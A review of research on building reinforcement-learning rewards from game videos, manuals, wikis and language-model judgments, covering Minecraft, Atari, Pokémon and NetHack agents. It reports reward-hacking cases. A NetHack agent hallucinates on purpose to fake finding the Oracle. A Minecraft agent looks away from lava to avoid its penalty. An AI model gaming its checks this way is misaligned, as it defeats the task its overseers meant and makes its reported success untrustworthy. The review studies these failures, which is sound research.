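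TimeRewarder tested this on ten simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a ball in a basket, with 100 videos of scripted robots for each task. The agent also received a signal when it succeeded. The method beat every rival on nine of the ten tasks, and it also beat the simulator's hand-written dense reward on nine. Without the success signal, agents made some progress within the 200,000 training steps but never finished a task.

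None of the ten tasks is a game, and the videos were all short, uncut and showed competent performances. Three of the tasks included a harder test. Combining one simulated video with 20 real videos of people doing the same thing by hand worked much better than using either source alone. So the model can learn from footage that looks quite different from the agent's own view, which is useful for learning from gameplay videos.

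The method has trouble with back-and-forth motion. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that reaches into a drawer, places an object inside and comes back out. The hand looks the same on the way in, four steps from the end, as on the way out, one step from the end. A model that sees only single frames predicts the average, 2.5 steps, so the reward no longer rises steadily. They suggest giving the model several past frames to distinguish the two. Such motion is common in games. In Minecraft, for example, a player leaves the house, mines iron and walks back to the same house.

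### What cuts would do

Edited game videos can distort how long each stage of play took, a problem the robot videos did not have. In an invented example, a player spends 10 minutes walking to a cave, 19 digging and 1 mining diamonds, but the uploaded video shows 10 seconds of the walk, 20 seconds of digging and the whole minute of mining.

If the model learned perfectly and its small steps added up to the whole, the total reward of 1 would be divided like this:

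| Stage | Time played | Share of reward, uncut video | Time shown after editing | Share of reward, edited video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the cave | 10 min | 33% | 10 s | 11% |
| Dig | 19 min | 63% | 20 s | 22% |
| Mine the diamonds | 1 min | 3% | 60 s | 67% |

An uncut video gives every second of play the same reward, but if an editor shortens the walk sixtyfold, a second with the diamonds earns sixty times as much as a second of walking. The actual result could be worse, because the model was not trained on most of the walk and has to estimate progress through it. A video that opens with a preview of the diamonds would also teach the model that diamonds come first.

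If the last checkpoint before a cut is at the front door and the next is at the cave, the agent earns nothing in between. It would have to find the cave by luck, which is the problem the checkpoints were meant to solve. A cut should affect VIPER less, since it spoils only the few predictions that span it, though VIPER too would have little footage of the walk.

Nobody seems to have run these comparisons on game videos. It would be easy enough to take uncut recordings, edit them the way a video maker would, and train agents on both versions.

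### A new world every time

Checkpoints work in Atari games because the agent plays through the same rooms as the recorded player. In Weights & Biases' *Tim & Heinrich — Democraticizing Reinforcement Learning Research*, an interview with two of the people behind the NetHack Learning Environment, one of them points out that an agent can basically memorise its way through such games. In NetHack or Minecraft, a cave from the player's recording doesn't exist in the agent's world, so a checkpoint inside it is useless.

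A method that matches the agent to particular recordings can fail after even small changes in starting conditions. Liu and colleagues varied where the robot and the objects started, and two rival methods that compare an agent's whole attempt with the recordings did badly. The researchers attribute this to the varied starts, because the agent's frames no longer lined up with any one video.

Measuring progress in time works much better, and the evidence comes from NetHack. *Learning About Progress from Experts* (Bruce, Anand and colleagues, 2023) used the same basic idea before TimeRewarder. Its model predicted the number of steps between two screens on a logarithmic scale, with a negative value if the second screen came first. The agent's extra reward was 0.01 times the predicted progress over its last eight steps.

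The recordings came from a public server that had logged games for 14 years. Players there did not pick their best games to publish, so selective uploading had little effect on the sample. But the researchers kept only games by the ten players who ranked highest on a measure that rewards winning with many different character types, which left 16,478 sessions.

Bruce and colleagues tested seven goals from the early game, such as reaching the fourth dungeon level or finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Each agent also received the reward for its goal. On the goals with frequent rewards, the progress reward did about as well as competing methods. On four of the goals with rare rewards, they report that competing methods earned nothing, while theirs succeeded. For comparison, intermediate human players found the Oracle in about 48% of their games.

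The model could do this in an unfamiliar dungeon because it had learned signs of progress that all dungeons share. Its predictions responded to the character's level, the depth, the gold, the armour and newly revealed parts of the map. The researchers had to hide the game's turn counter because the model could have read the time from the screen. A "100 Days" video that displays the day number would pose the same problem.

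They also ran a small experiment on detours. On an empty grid of 200 by 200 squares, the recorded player moved at random 97.5% of the time and towards the goal 2.5% of the time. The agent trained on the progress reward took much more direct paths than the recordings. With enough recordings, different players' wrong turns cancel out, but a habit that all the players share would not. The reward would therefore still favour the standard route even if a better one existed.

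In NetHack itself, the agents collected predicted progress faster than the experts did, but Bruce and colleagues describe their play as relatively reckless, whereas humans are careful and conservative. A likely reason is that caution has little effect on the things the model learned to track. For example, resting to heal changes neither depth nor gold. Most of the tests also ended as soon as the agent reached its goal, so its injuries had no later consequences.

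A reward for following a recorded playthrough needs a game that moves in one direction. Bruce and colleagues warn that it isn't enough for tasks that go in cycles or require keeping something steady, like balancing a pole. Much ordinary Minecraft play is cyclical. A player eats, tends the farm, repairs the wall and sleeps, and the next morning looks much like the last. Even with a complete, unedited recording of that day, an agent would get almost no reward for repeating it.

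## Rewards and goals taken from manuals, wikis and walkthroughs

A written guide has an advantage over a recording when gameplay repeats in cycles. If a guide tells players to eat when they are hungry, a researcher can reward the agent each time it does so.

To turn a text into a source of reward, somebody has to connect its words to events in the game. Some researchers attach a reward to events that a text describes as good or bad. Others turn a text into a list of subgoals and reward the agent for reaching each one. More recently, researchers have given guides to language models that pick the moves, or have let the models rely on guides they remember. These models don't learn from a reward while they play, so their results are evidence about guides and only indirectly about rewards.

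### Atari manuals

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, built a reward out of the two- or three-page manuals that developers published with old Atari games. Their method, Read and Reward, has four steps:

1. **Objects.** A word-frequency measure picks out the ten most important objects in the manual.
2. **Answers.** RoBERTa, a language model that copies answers out of a text, looks for passages on four general questions, such as the aim of the game and how to score. It also looks for what happens when the player hits each object.
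3. **Judgement.** Macaw, a larger language model, receives these passages and answers yes or no to whether a player who wants to win should hit the object.
4. **Reward.** Whenever the object's box on the screen overlaps the player's, the agent gains 5 points for a yes or loses 5 for a no.

The third step is necessary because manuals leave a lot for the reader to work out. The Skiing manual gives the fastest time as the aim and mentions elsewhere that players lose time when they hit an obstacle, but it never states that trees are bad for the final result. The copying step can also include irrelevant text, such as "Have fun and god bless!" at the end of its answer about the aim of Skiing.

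Wu and colleagues tested the method on Skiing, Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. In the last three, they withheld the score until the end of the game to imitate tasks where rewards are rare. The table shows scores without and with the manual for four learning algorithms.

| Game | A2C | PPO | R2D1 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 → −5 | −23 → −6 | −23 → −1 | −23 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 → 580 | 204 → 253 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 708 → 1,000 |
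| Breakout | 2 → 14 | 2 → 9 | 2 → 10 | 2 → 38 |

In Tennis, −23 means losing almost every point and 0 means drawing level, so that is a big improvement. The gains in Ms. Pac-Man are less certain. Over three training runs, A2C scored 455 ± 63 with the manual and 387 ± 66 without it. In the same set of runs, A2C's listed Breakout score with the manual is −4.5, which would be worse than without it. This is probably a misprint, because Breakout has no negative scores.

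When the agents received their score during play, as they normally would, the manual sped up learning but did not raise the final scores. The manual had mostly replaced information that the game already provides. Such a replacement is still useful in a game like Minecraft, which has no score.

The method also needs the positions of the objects in the game. For three of the games, the researchers read these from the console's memory. Only the Skiing agent worked from the screen, and its vision models sometimes treated the skier and a tree as one object, so the agent escaped the penalty for hitting it. It still scored 60% better than random play. Agent57, the strongest Atari agent at the time, did much better on Skiing but needed around 80 billion frames.

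### What a manual lists and what a guide recommends

In a manual, developers list the objects, controls and scoring, whether or not players will care about them. They leave out what they want players to discover, and they can't include tricks they don't know about. Fan guides usually come from people who have finished the game, and they recommend where to go first and what to skip. For example, a Breakout manual covers the points for hitting bricks, while an experienced player would add the well-known trick of opening a tunnel at the edge of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

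Fan guides are therefore more selective, but Read and Reward would benefit little from this, because it already loses most of the advice in manuals. The Ms. Pac-Man manual suggests waiting near an energy pill and teasing the ghosts before eating the pill, which lets the player eat ghosts for extra points. Read and Reward makes one yes-or-no judgment about each object for the whole game, and the judgment for ghosts is no. Under the rules above, an agent that followed the manual's advice would be penalized 5 points for every ghost it ate.

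Wu and colleagues compared two sources by replacing the manuals with the "Gameplay" sections of Wikipedia articles, and all twelve scores in the table came out the same. The Wikipedia section for Pac-Man has fewer than four lines and the manual has two pages, but both texts produce the same reward if they lead to the same yes or no for each object. A fan guide would probably produce the same reward too. The reward avoids the biases of guides only because it can't express a route. Comparing manuals with fan guides would need a method whose reward can express a route.

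### Minecraft recipes as a list of goals

A list of subgoals can express a route. DECKARD, the crafting agent that also used a MineCLIP reward, got its list from Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained to write code. Nottingham and colleagues gave Codex two example entries, for a diamond and a diamond pickaxe, and had it fill in the recipe and required tools for each of 391 Minecraft items. They then checked the answers against the game:

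| Codex's answers | All 391 items | 37 items around tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether players collect or craft the item | 57% | 100% |
| Correct on the need for a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% |
| Correct ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| Correct ingredients and amounts | 55% | 69% |
| Includes a requirement that doesn't exist | 42% | 8% |
| Leaves out a real requirement | 35% | 26% |

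Nottingham and colleagues note that Codex does better on the tool items, which are more common. This is weak evidence of reporting bias, even though people write far more about pickaxes than about purpur pillars, an obscure decorative block. Of the 37 items, 25 are the same five tools in five materials, and the prompt already contained the recipe for one of them, so Codex could have got many of the others right by swapping the diamonds in that recipe for iron or stone.

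DECKARD treats the recipes as guesses. It picks an item that should be one step beyond what it can already make, tries to get it, and records what it had before it succeeded. Codex had listed glass as something players pick up without tools or crafting. The agent found out how to make it and corrected the entry.

Even with these errors, the guesses saved a lot of practice. DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps with them. Without them it took 32 million, because the agent also trained itself to collect about fifteen things along the way. The researchers also deliberately corrupted correct recipes, by adding sand as an ingredient or deleting real requirements, and the guided agent still learned faster than the unguided one.

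Such a list may leave out the same routes that guides leave out, depending on what is in it. Recipes are rules of the game and apply whatever anyone recommends. But players can also get some items from chests or by trading with villagers, and a list of recipes doesn't cover those routes.

DECKARD also keeps only the first way it finds to get an item, on the assumption that this is the simplest. Nottingham and colleagues give the example of coal, which players can mine or make by burning wood in a furnace. When the agent has a target item, it explores only along the predicted path until it has failed there a set number of times. It therefore corrects a wrong recipe eventually, but it may never look for an alternative to one that works slowly. Nottingham and colleagues did not test this, and it probably makes little difference on a path as short as the one to a stone pickaxe.

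### Reward code written by GPT-4

A language model can also write the reward function itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, gave GPT-4 a description of a Minecraft task and had it write two short programs. One judges whether the agent has reached the goal or met disaster, and the other judges whether the current step helps. Only the signs of their answers count:

$$R=\operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse})+0.1\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

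A second prompt has GPT-4 check the code for mistakes. After a round of training, a third has it look at the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggest changes.

The researchers write that they kept game strategy out of the task descriptions, but the one for finding diamonds places the agent at "y level 11, the most common level to find diamonds", with an iron pickaxe in hand. Players look up this sort of fact on wikis, and it removes a good part of the search. The level was correct for Minecraft 1.11, the version they used. A 2021 update made the world deeper, and diamonds are now most common dozens of blocks further down, so the same description would put an agent at the wrong depth today.

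Before it received any reward, the agent had learned to play from about 153 hours of play by GITM, an agent that combines a language model with text-based knowledge of the game. This starting agent found diamonds in 38.9% of attempts. Training it on GPT-4's first reward, with no checking or revision, lowered the success rate to 35.1%. Checking the reward code raised the rate to 40.5%, and adding the analysis of failures raised it to 45.2%. Training with a MineCLIP reward gave 40.5%.

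Much of the improvement came from how the reward handled lava. The first reward already included a penalty for losing health, but agents kept dying in lava. GPT-4 then added a penalty for having lava in view, and the agent learned to look up or down so that it couldn't see the lava. Limiting the camera angle fixed that. Decent Minecraft guides warn about lava, and GPT-4 was presumably trained on several, so it probably already had the knowledge, but it took failed attempts to get that knowledge into the reward in a form that worked.

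### Remembered guides in Pokémon

These reward methods date from 2023, when language models were much weaker. Newer models can play games directly, and they have already learned from guides in their training data.

In the original Pokémon games, guards block the way into one city until the player gives them a drink from a vending machine on a department store roof. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, they require a special item called Tea. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, confirms that Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the two versions while playing an original game, where Tea doesn't exist. The model spent "many, many hours" trying to find the Tea or hand it over. For a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game.

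The model took a goal from memory and pursued it through its own planning, with no reward involved. It had probably recalled the right kind of guide but for the wrong edition. The error has little to do with a preference for feats, since getting the Tea is an ordinary step in the remakes. A reward function that rewarded obtaining Tea would have the same fault, and an agent training on it would never receive that reward.

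A model's memory does help when it fits the game. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models how to progress through several Pokémon games. The models answered almost perfectly for the official Red and Crystal versions, but got less than 30% right for Brown and Prism, two fan-made games with little documentation.

The researchers then had an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash play them. In Red, its first subgoal was to leave town to trigger a scene with Professor Oak. Within 100 rounds of planning and acting, it had gotten its first Pokémon, beaten a rival and reached the next city. It later got stuck because it forgot it already had a Pokémon. In Brown, it went from house to house in the starting town, never left, and never got a Pokémon.

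Ashok and colleagues attribute the failure in Brown to missing knowledge, but misleading knowledge might explain it just as well. In Red and Crystal, the professor who hands out the first Pokémon lives in the player's home town, while in Brown he is in the next town to the south. A player who expected Brown to follow the official games would search the houses of the starting town, as the agent did. The results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

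### Playing with and without hints

Neither Pokémon study tested the same model with and without a walkthrough. The closest comparison is *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which had language models play 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s, with up to 500 moves per game. Each model played once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in its prompt. Unlike walkthroughs, the booklets give hints in stages, many of them cryptic, and the player has to work out which ones apply.

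Phan and colleagues measured progress as the share of labelled milestones that a model reached, averaged over the games:

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% |

The stronger models gained the most, probably because they were better at matching a hint to their situation. Even with the booklets, most models failed to finish most of the games. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would presumably do better with or without the booklets.

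The milestones are a list of goals, each a necessary step towards finishing the game. Phan and colleagues introduced them because the games' own points often reward exploration, and mention that one game, *The Witness*, can have up to 30 endings. The list is a sensible measure of progress, but it gives no credit for detours a player might enjoy.

Ashok and colleagues trained agents to seek unfamiliar screens, then had a language model write a guide based on the most novel stretches of play. When a game-playing model received this advice, its success rate rose from 72% to 88% in one Bomberman game but fell by about a quarter or more in two detective adventures. The average over all ten games rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Selecting moments for novelty somewhat resembles how players choose highlights to upload, but it is unclear whether this selection method caused the losses.

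### Do standard routes work?

One reply to worries about guides is that standard routes are standard because they work. Thousands of players have tried them, so an agent that follows one will make at least some progress.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that allows a partial test. A language model writes out every button press for a level, the game plays the list back, and the model is told whether it reached the goal and how many frames it took. It then revises the list, usually for 200 rounds. Some models started with nothing, and others with a slow route that worked. The table gives the number of frames taken to reach the goal, where fewer is better.

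| Condition | SuperTux, first level | Super Mario Land, level 1-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The slow route itself | 9,498 | 6,017 |
| Best result starting from it | 8,412 | 5,145 |
| Successful results starting from nothing | 1,918 to 2,432 | 2,835 to 4,113 |
| Starting from the slow route, with up to 200 test plays per round | 1,847 to 2,228 | 2,314 (one model) |

The models that received the slow SuperTux route stayed within 12% of its time. When they started without a route, five of the six ended up about four to five times as fast, and the sixth, GLM 5.2, never reached the goal. So the reply is right that a working route can rescue a weak player, but here it also held back most of the models. In the last row, where the models could easily test many variants, they abandoned the slow route and came close to the best human times.

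This is a hard test for the reply, because the researchers deliberately chose slow routes, while the routes players recommend have usually had a lot of the waste removed. In another experiment, closer to that situation, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a Super Mario Bros. run that a player had refined with software tools and published in 2003. In 200 rounds, the model saved three frames out of 18,834, about a twentieth of a second. An agent that aims for speed therefore loses very little by following a route that good.

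The route may not be the best possible one. The site that hosts the 2003 run marks it as obsolete because players have since found a faster one, and Fujinuma and colleagues mention a glitch that a speedrunner discovered 40 years after the game came out.

They also compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, an open-source game of the same type that people have written much less about. The models started from a working route in each game. In Pokémon, every model improved the route, but never by more than 1%. In Tuxemon, four of the ten models never produced a run that reached the first gym, while the best two improved the route by 6.9% and 5.9%. Familiarity with Pokémon may have made the models more reliable without making them more inventive, but this is a guess because the two starting routes differed in quality.

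None of these models was trained with a reward for following the route. They could leave it at any time, and they were instructed to be fast. An agent rewarded for completing a guide's steps has even less reason to leave the route.

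## NetHack: rewards from a language model's knowledge of the game

The Pokémon agents used what they had learned from guides to choose their moves. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model's knowledge of NetHack to create a reward. They showed Meta's Llama 2 pairs of events from the game, asked which event in each pair was better, and trained an agent with a reward based on the answers. The model's preferences presumably came from the large amount that people have written about NetHack.

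### What NetHack players write down

The NetHack wiki has pages on monsters, items and types of level, as well as strategy pages. The usual advice is to start cautiously. Players go down a few levels, visit a town in a side branch called the Gnomish Mines, and solve the box-pushing puzzles of another branch, Sokoban, for the prize at the end before they go deep. Much later, they do a quest that depends on their character's class and reach a castle that holds a wand of wishing. This route is standard but looser than Minecraft's, because players can skip the side branches.

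Players broadly agree on equipment too. They call the items winners tend to carry an "ascension kit", after the game's word for winning. It usually includes something that reflects attacks and something that resists magic. Most characters die long before they own any of it, so these items appear much more often in players' writing than in their games.

Players also write about their deaths, which partly offsets the bias toward success in the community's writing. They call the embarrassing ones "yet another stupid death" and post them alongside their wins. In one classic story, a character wearing gloves picks up a dead cockatrice, a monster that turns anyone who touches it to stone, and swings it as a weapon. The character then falls into a pit, lands on the cockatrice and turns to stone. Readers of such stories learn what to avoid as well as what to aim for.

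It still has reporting bias, because players post about deaths that are funny or instructive, which usually excludes deaths like being killed by a pack of jackals on the first level.

Motif does not use wiki pages directly. It relies on what Llama 2 learned in training, and Meta has not published a list of the training texts. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 about NetHack, its answer correctly included the release year, the goal, permanent death and the game's descent from the older game Rogue. Another language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. The wiki is a likely source of Llama 2's knowledge because it is public and large, but this is an inference, and a short encyclopaedia article would have supplied the same facts.

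### How Motif builds its reward

About 10% to 20% of NetHack's screens show a short text message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions for what was happening.

The captions came from games played by an existing agent. The researchers trained ten copies of it on the game's score for a billion steps each, and recorded each copy playing 100 games every 100 million steps. This gave them about ten million screens, from which they drew 500,000 pairs.

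The researchers gave Llama 2 only the two captions from each pair. They prompted it to write down its knowledge of NetHack and the goal of the game, analyse the captions, and then name the one more likely to lead to progress, or neither. It gave a usable answer about 90% of the time. If the two captions were identical, the researchers recorded "neither" without querying the model.

They then trained a small neural network, the reward model, to give each caption a number *r*<sub>φ</sub> that agreed with these choices. The network turns two numbers into a probability that the first caption is the better one:

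$$P_\phi(o_1\succ o_2)=\frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}+e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

Call this probability *P*. Training makes the following loss small, where *q* is 1 if Llama 2 chose the first caption, 0 if it chose the second and ½ if it answered "neither":

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\,q\log P+(1-q)\log(1-P)\,\big]$$

Suppose the network gives "You find a hidden door." a 2 and "It's solid stone." a 0. The probability for the door is then e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If Llama 2 chose the door, the loss for this pair is 0.13. If it chose the stone, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two numbers towards each other. If it answered "neither", the loss is 1.13 and would reach its minimum of 0.69 if the two numbers were equal.

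The network reads only the caption, letter by letter, so it gives the same reward for "You descend the stairs." whether the character is healthy or about to starve.

After shifting and scaling the numbers to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the researchers turned them into the agent's intrinsic reward:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m)\geq\epsilon]\cdot\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

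Here *m* is the message and *N(m)* counts how often it has appeared in the current game. The researchers set ε to the median reward and β to 3. The agent gets nothing for a message whose value is below the median. Otherwise, it gets the full value the first time the message appears, an eighth of that the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. However often the message repeats, the total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward.

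The threshold limits what Motif could gain from stories of deaths. Llama 2's training on these stories may lead it to rank a dangerous event's caption low, but a low-ranked caption earns zero reward rather than a penalty. The agent loses only the reward it would have collected after dying. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold discards meaning, but accept this to reduce the noise from Llama 2's mistakes.

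### What the agents did

In the best-known result, an agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on both scored higher still. Adding a common reward for reaching unfamiliar situations to the score barely improved on training with the score alone. Klissarov and colleagues averaged these results over ten training runs.

The score-trained agent learned to hurry down the stairs, because the score rises with each new level and with the gold found there, so it reached dangerous levels with a weak character. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent with both rewards used its better fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner than the Motif agent.

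Three more tasks gave 50 points for reaching the second, third and fourth dungeon levels respectively, and nothing before that. On the easiest, agents trained with Motif learned faster than those rewarded for finding unfamiliar situations, but ended up slightly behind them. On the other two, the Motif agents made good progress, while the main rival methods never succeeded. A fourth task gave 50 points for finding the Oracle, the character several levels down that Bruce and colleagues' agents reached with the help of experts' recordings. With both rewards, the Motif agents succeeded in about 30% of attempts, although the next section shows that this figure is misleading.

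The reward model's favourite and least favourite messages show what the agent was working for:

| Among the most preferred | Among the least preferred |
|---|---|
| "The door opens." | "Unknown command 'M'." |
| "With great effort you move the boulder." | "You swap places with your kitten." |
| "You descend the stairs." | "It yowls." |
| "You find a hidden door." | "You collapse under your load." |
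| "You kill the newt!" | "Really attack Sneem?" |
| "You see here a runed dagger." | "A glowing potion is too hot to drink." |
| "It's a wall." | "Everything looks SO boring now." |

Few of the language model's favourites are difficult achievements. A newt is about the weakest monster in the game, and any player opens dozens of doors. Klissarov and colleagues point out that opening a door is valuable because of what may lie behind it. The agent therefore receives the reward a few steps before it discovers anything, which makes learning easier.

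This is weak evidence against a bias towards feats, though, because the trained agents that supplied the captions rarely did anything spectacular. Llama 2 could not show a preference for a wand of wishing, for example, if no pair of captions mentioned one. The events it judged depended on the skill of the agents collecting the data, whereas in the video methods they depend on what players choose to record.

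Some of the preferences look like knowledge of the game. "Runed dagger" is NetHack's name for an unidentified elven dagger, and experienced players like to collect daggers for throwing. But someone who had never heard of NetHack would also guess that a dagger is worth having. Other preferences are plainly wrong, such as the one for "It's a wall.", which appears when the character walks into one. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that the model generally preferred longer messages.

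In one of the researchers' example answers, Llama 2 prefers a message about "a staircase up" and an orcish helm to solid stone because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. They present the answer as an example of looking ahead, but a staircase up leads to a shallower level. The choice is still defensible because of the helm.

### How the agent hallucinated the Oracle

When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agent was finding the Oracle, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It had learned this instead:

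1. It stays alive, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, and the character starts to hallucinate. Monsters now appear as other creatures, such as a yeti on the first level.
3. It finds a monster and does not attack, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If it survives for long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle. The task's test only checks whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so the agent gets its 50 points.

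To measure the intended task, the researchers added the condition that the character must not be hallucinating. Motif still found the Oracle in some attempts, but less often. The 30% therefore isn't comparable to the figure for intermediate human players, who found the Oracle in about 48% of games.

They then reworded the prompt for Llama 2. The new version calls the captions "messages" instead of "descriptions", asks for comments on uncertainty, and asks which message is more likely to show improvement towards the goal. Neither version mentions the Oracle or hallucination. With the reworded prompt, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. On the score task, the rewording made no significant difference.

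Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to bad behaviour together. The name slightly understates the problem with the task reward, which was flawed from the start. An agent trained on the 50 points alone didn't cheat, but it didn't find the Oracle either, so it was never in a position to exploit the flaw. Adding Motif's reward made the agent competent enough to exploit it.

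The favourite messages may explain how it did that. They include "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" and a similar question about a rothe, another animal. An agent rewarded for such questions has a reason to kill things and try to eat them, and eventually one of them will be a yellow mold. The researchers did not test this explanation. Either way, the trick doesn't seem to come from players writing disproportionately about feats. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their makers.

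### Separating the causes of the preferences

At least four things besides what people have written about NetHack helped to shape Motif's reward.

In their default prompt, Klissarov and colleagues tell Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". That advice could explain many of the favourite messages, so they also tried a "zero-knowledge" prompt that gives the game's name but no advice. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still played well, which is the best evidence that Llama 2 had learned an idea of good play from its own training. Putting the advice back improved the score considerably, so the advice mattered as well.

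Other hints pushed the agents in other directions. The table compares three of them with the zero-knowledge prompt, with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs:

| Agent | What the prompt asked for | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Gold, without fighting or going down | 106% more gold (64% to 157%) |
| Descender | Going down, without fighting or gold | 17% more descents (9% to 26%) |
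| Monster Slayer | Fighting, without gold or going down | 150% more kills (140% to 161%) |

The Monster Slayer's reward model moved "Really attack the little dog?" up its ranking, although the dog is the player's pet. One sentence in the prompt could evidently override whatever Llama 2 had learned about pets. The small change for the Descender may mean that the zero-knowledge prompt already favoured going down, or that going down is difficult.

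**Tuning on human preferences.** The researchers used the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had also trained to give answers that people rated highly. This training could explain why kicking a kitten ranks near the bottom. Agents trained on the game's score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, since the kill earns points and a living pet takes kills from the player. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed theirs in 33.4%, with a spread of 25 points.

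Guides would also discourage killing a pet, because it brings the character bad luck. Low-ranked messages earn zero rather than a penalty, so the Motif agent may just have had less to gain from killing the pet. Running the experiment with the version of Llama 2 without this extra training would help separate the first explanation from the others.

Dividing by the cubed message count, *N(m)*³, favours messages the agent has rarely seen in the current game, regardless of their content. An agent that kills twenty newts gets about 1.2 times the reward for one newt, while an agent that kills twenty different kinds of monster gets the full reward for each. Collecting gold also keeps earning reward, because "3 gold pieces" and "4 gold pieces" are different messages. Some of the exploration that seems to reflect Llama 2's judgment may come from this formula.

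Motif needs the count. When the researchers set β to 0, which removes the count from the reward, the agent got stuck trying to use armour and weapons that the task's controls did not let it handle. Llama 2's preferences favoured the equipment, so the agent kept earning reward for these attempts.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes ONI, a later system that learns the reward while the agent plays, so nobody has to record games beforehand. The researchers also tested a much cruder reward that doesn't use a language model's judgments. It adds up standard numerical vectors for the words in a message, does the same for the default prompt's sentence about monsters, gold and stairs, and measures how similar the two totals are.

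Together, the two studies cover most of the combinations:

| Reward for a message | Divided by the count? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's preference | Yes | Beats the score-trained agent and progresses on the tasks with rare rewards |
| Llama 2's preference | No | Gets stuck in loops |
| 1 for every message | Apparently yes | No clear gain on score, no progress towards the Oracle |
| Word similarity to the prompt's sentence | Yes | Close to Motif, sometimes equal |
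| Word similarity to the prompt's sentence | No | No success on any of three tasks |

On these tasks, the count was necessary but not enough, and the text helped. But comparing words with one sentence written by the researchers helped nearly as much as using Llama 2 to evaluate the messages, so it is hard to credit Motif's performance there to detailed knowledge of NetHack, let alone to the wiki.

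The crude reward failed on subtler instructions. It produced nearly identical agents whether the instruction was to collect gold and not kill monsters or to kill monsters and not collect gold, because both instructions contain the same words. ONI's agents followed the two instructions correctly.

Motif's caption pairs came from the play of agents trained on the game's score, so its reward depended indirectly on the score, even though it outperformed the score as a training signal. Zheng and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume such agents are available for a game with no usable score.

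Klissarov and colleagues removed every pair that included a screen from a game above a certain score. With a limit of 700 points, Motif performed almost as well. With a limit of 400, it failed, but only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained, so the amount of data may have mattered more than its quality. Cutting the highest- and lowest-scoring games had a similar effect. Llama 2 apparently doesn't need to see good play to rank early events sensibly, which is an advantage over rewards for imitating a recording.

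### Learning the reward during play

ONI trains the agent and the reward together. The system queues each unlabelled message the agent meets for a language model on another machine, while the agent keeps playing. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model in Motif. Over two billion steps of play, it labelled about 810,000 messages, a tiny fraction of what the agent saw, because the game runs much faster than the language model.

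Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of using the labels:

- **Lookup.** The language model marks each message as helpful or not, and the agent gets 1 point for a message already marked helpful. An unlabelled message earns nothing.
- **Classification.** A small network learns from the same marks and also judges messages the language model hasn't seen.
- **Ranking.** The language model compares pairs, as in Motif.

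All three used Motif's count. The classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well. Without any reward from the game, the classifier beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. The simple lookup came close, probably because the early game repeats the same few useful messages. Ranking was no better than yes-or-no labels.

These labels depend even more on the researchers than Motif's did. ONI's prompt for single messages includes worked examples that rate killing a goblin and picking up five gold pieces as "extremely helpful" and a closed door as neutral. Success on the Oracle task should also be interpreted with some caution, because Zheng and colleagues kept the task although they knew that agents could solve it by cheating.

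In the original Motif experiments, the largest Llama 2 model produced better agents than the smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. Either the newer small model knows more about NetHack than the old one did, or these tasks need very little knowledge. The word comparison makes the second explanation more plausible, though both may be true.

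In a side experiment with the ranking version, the researchers tried a different selection of messages, storing each distinct one only once, which left about 70,000 for the language model to compare. Blank messages, which make up most of those seen in play, then appeared no more often than rare ones. The agent failed to learn with this set, but it learned well when they kept every repetition, so that common messages came up as often as they did in play. They suspect that the set without repetitions gave too few comparisons to value common messages correctly.

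That is a measured case of a reward going wrong because its data had too few ordinary moments, although the data came from a program's play and not from footage that players chose. It suggests that using events from a wiki in place of the agent's captions could also cause problems, because a wiki gives each monster one page no matter how often players meet it.

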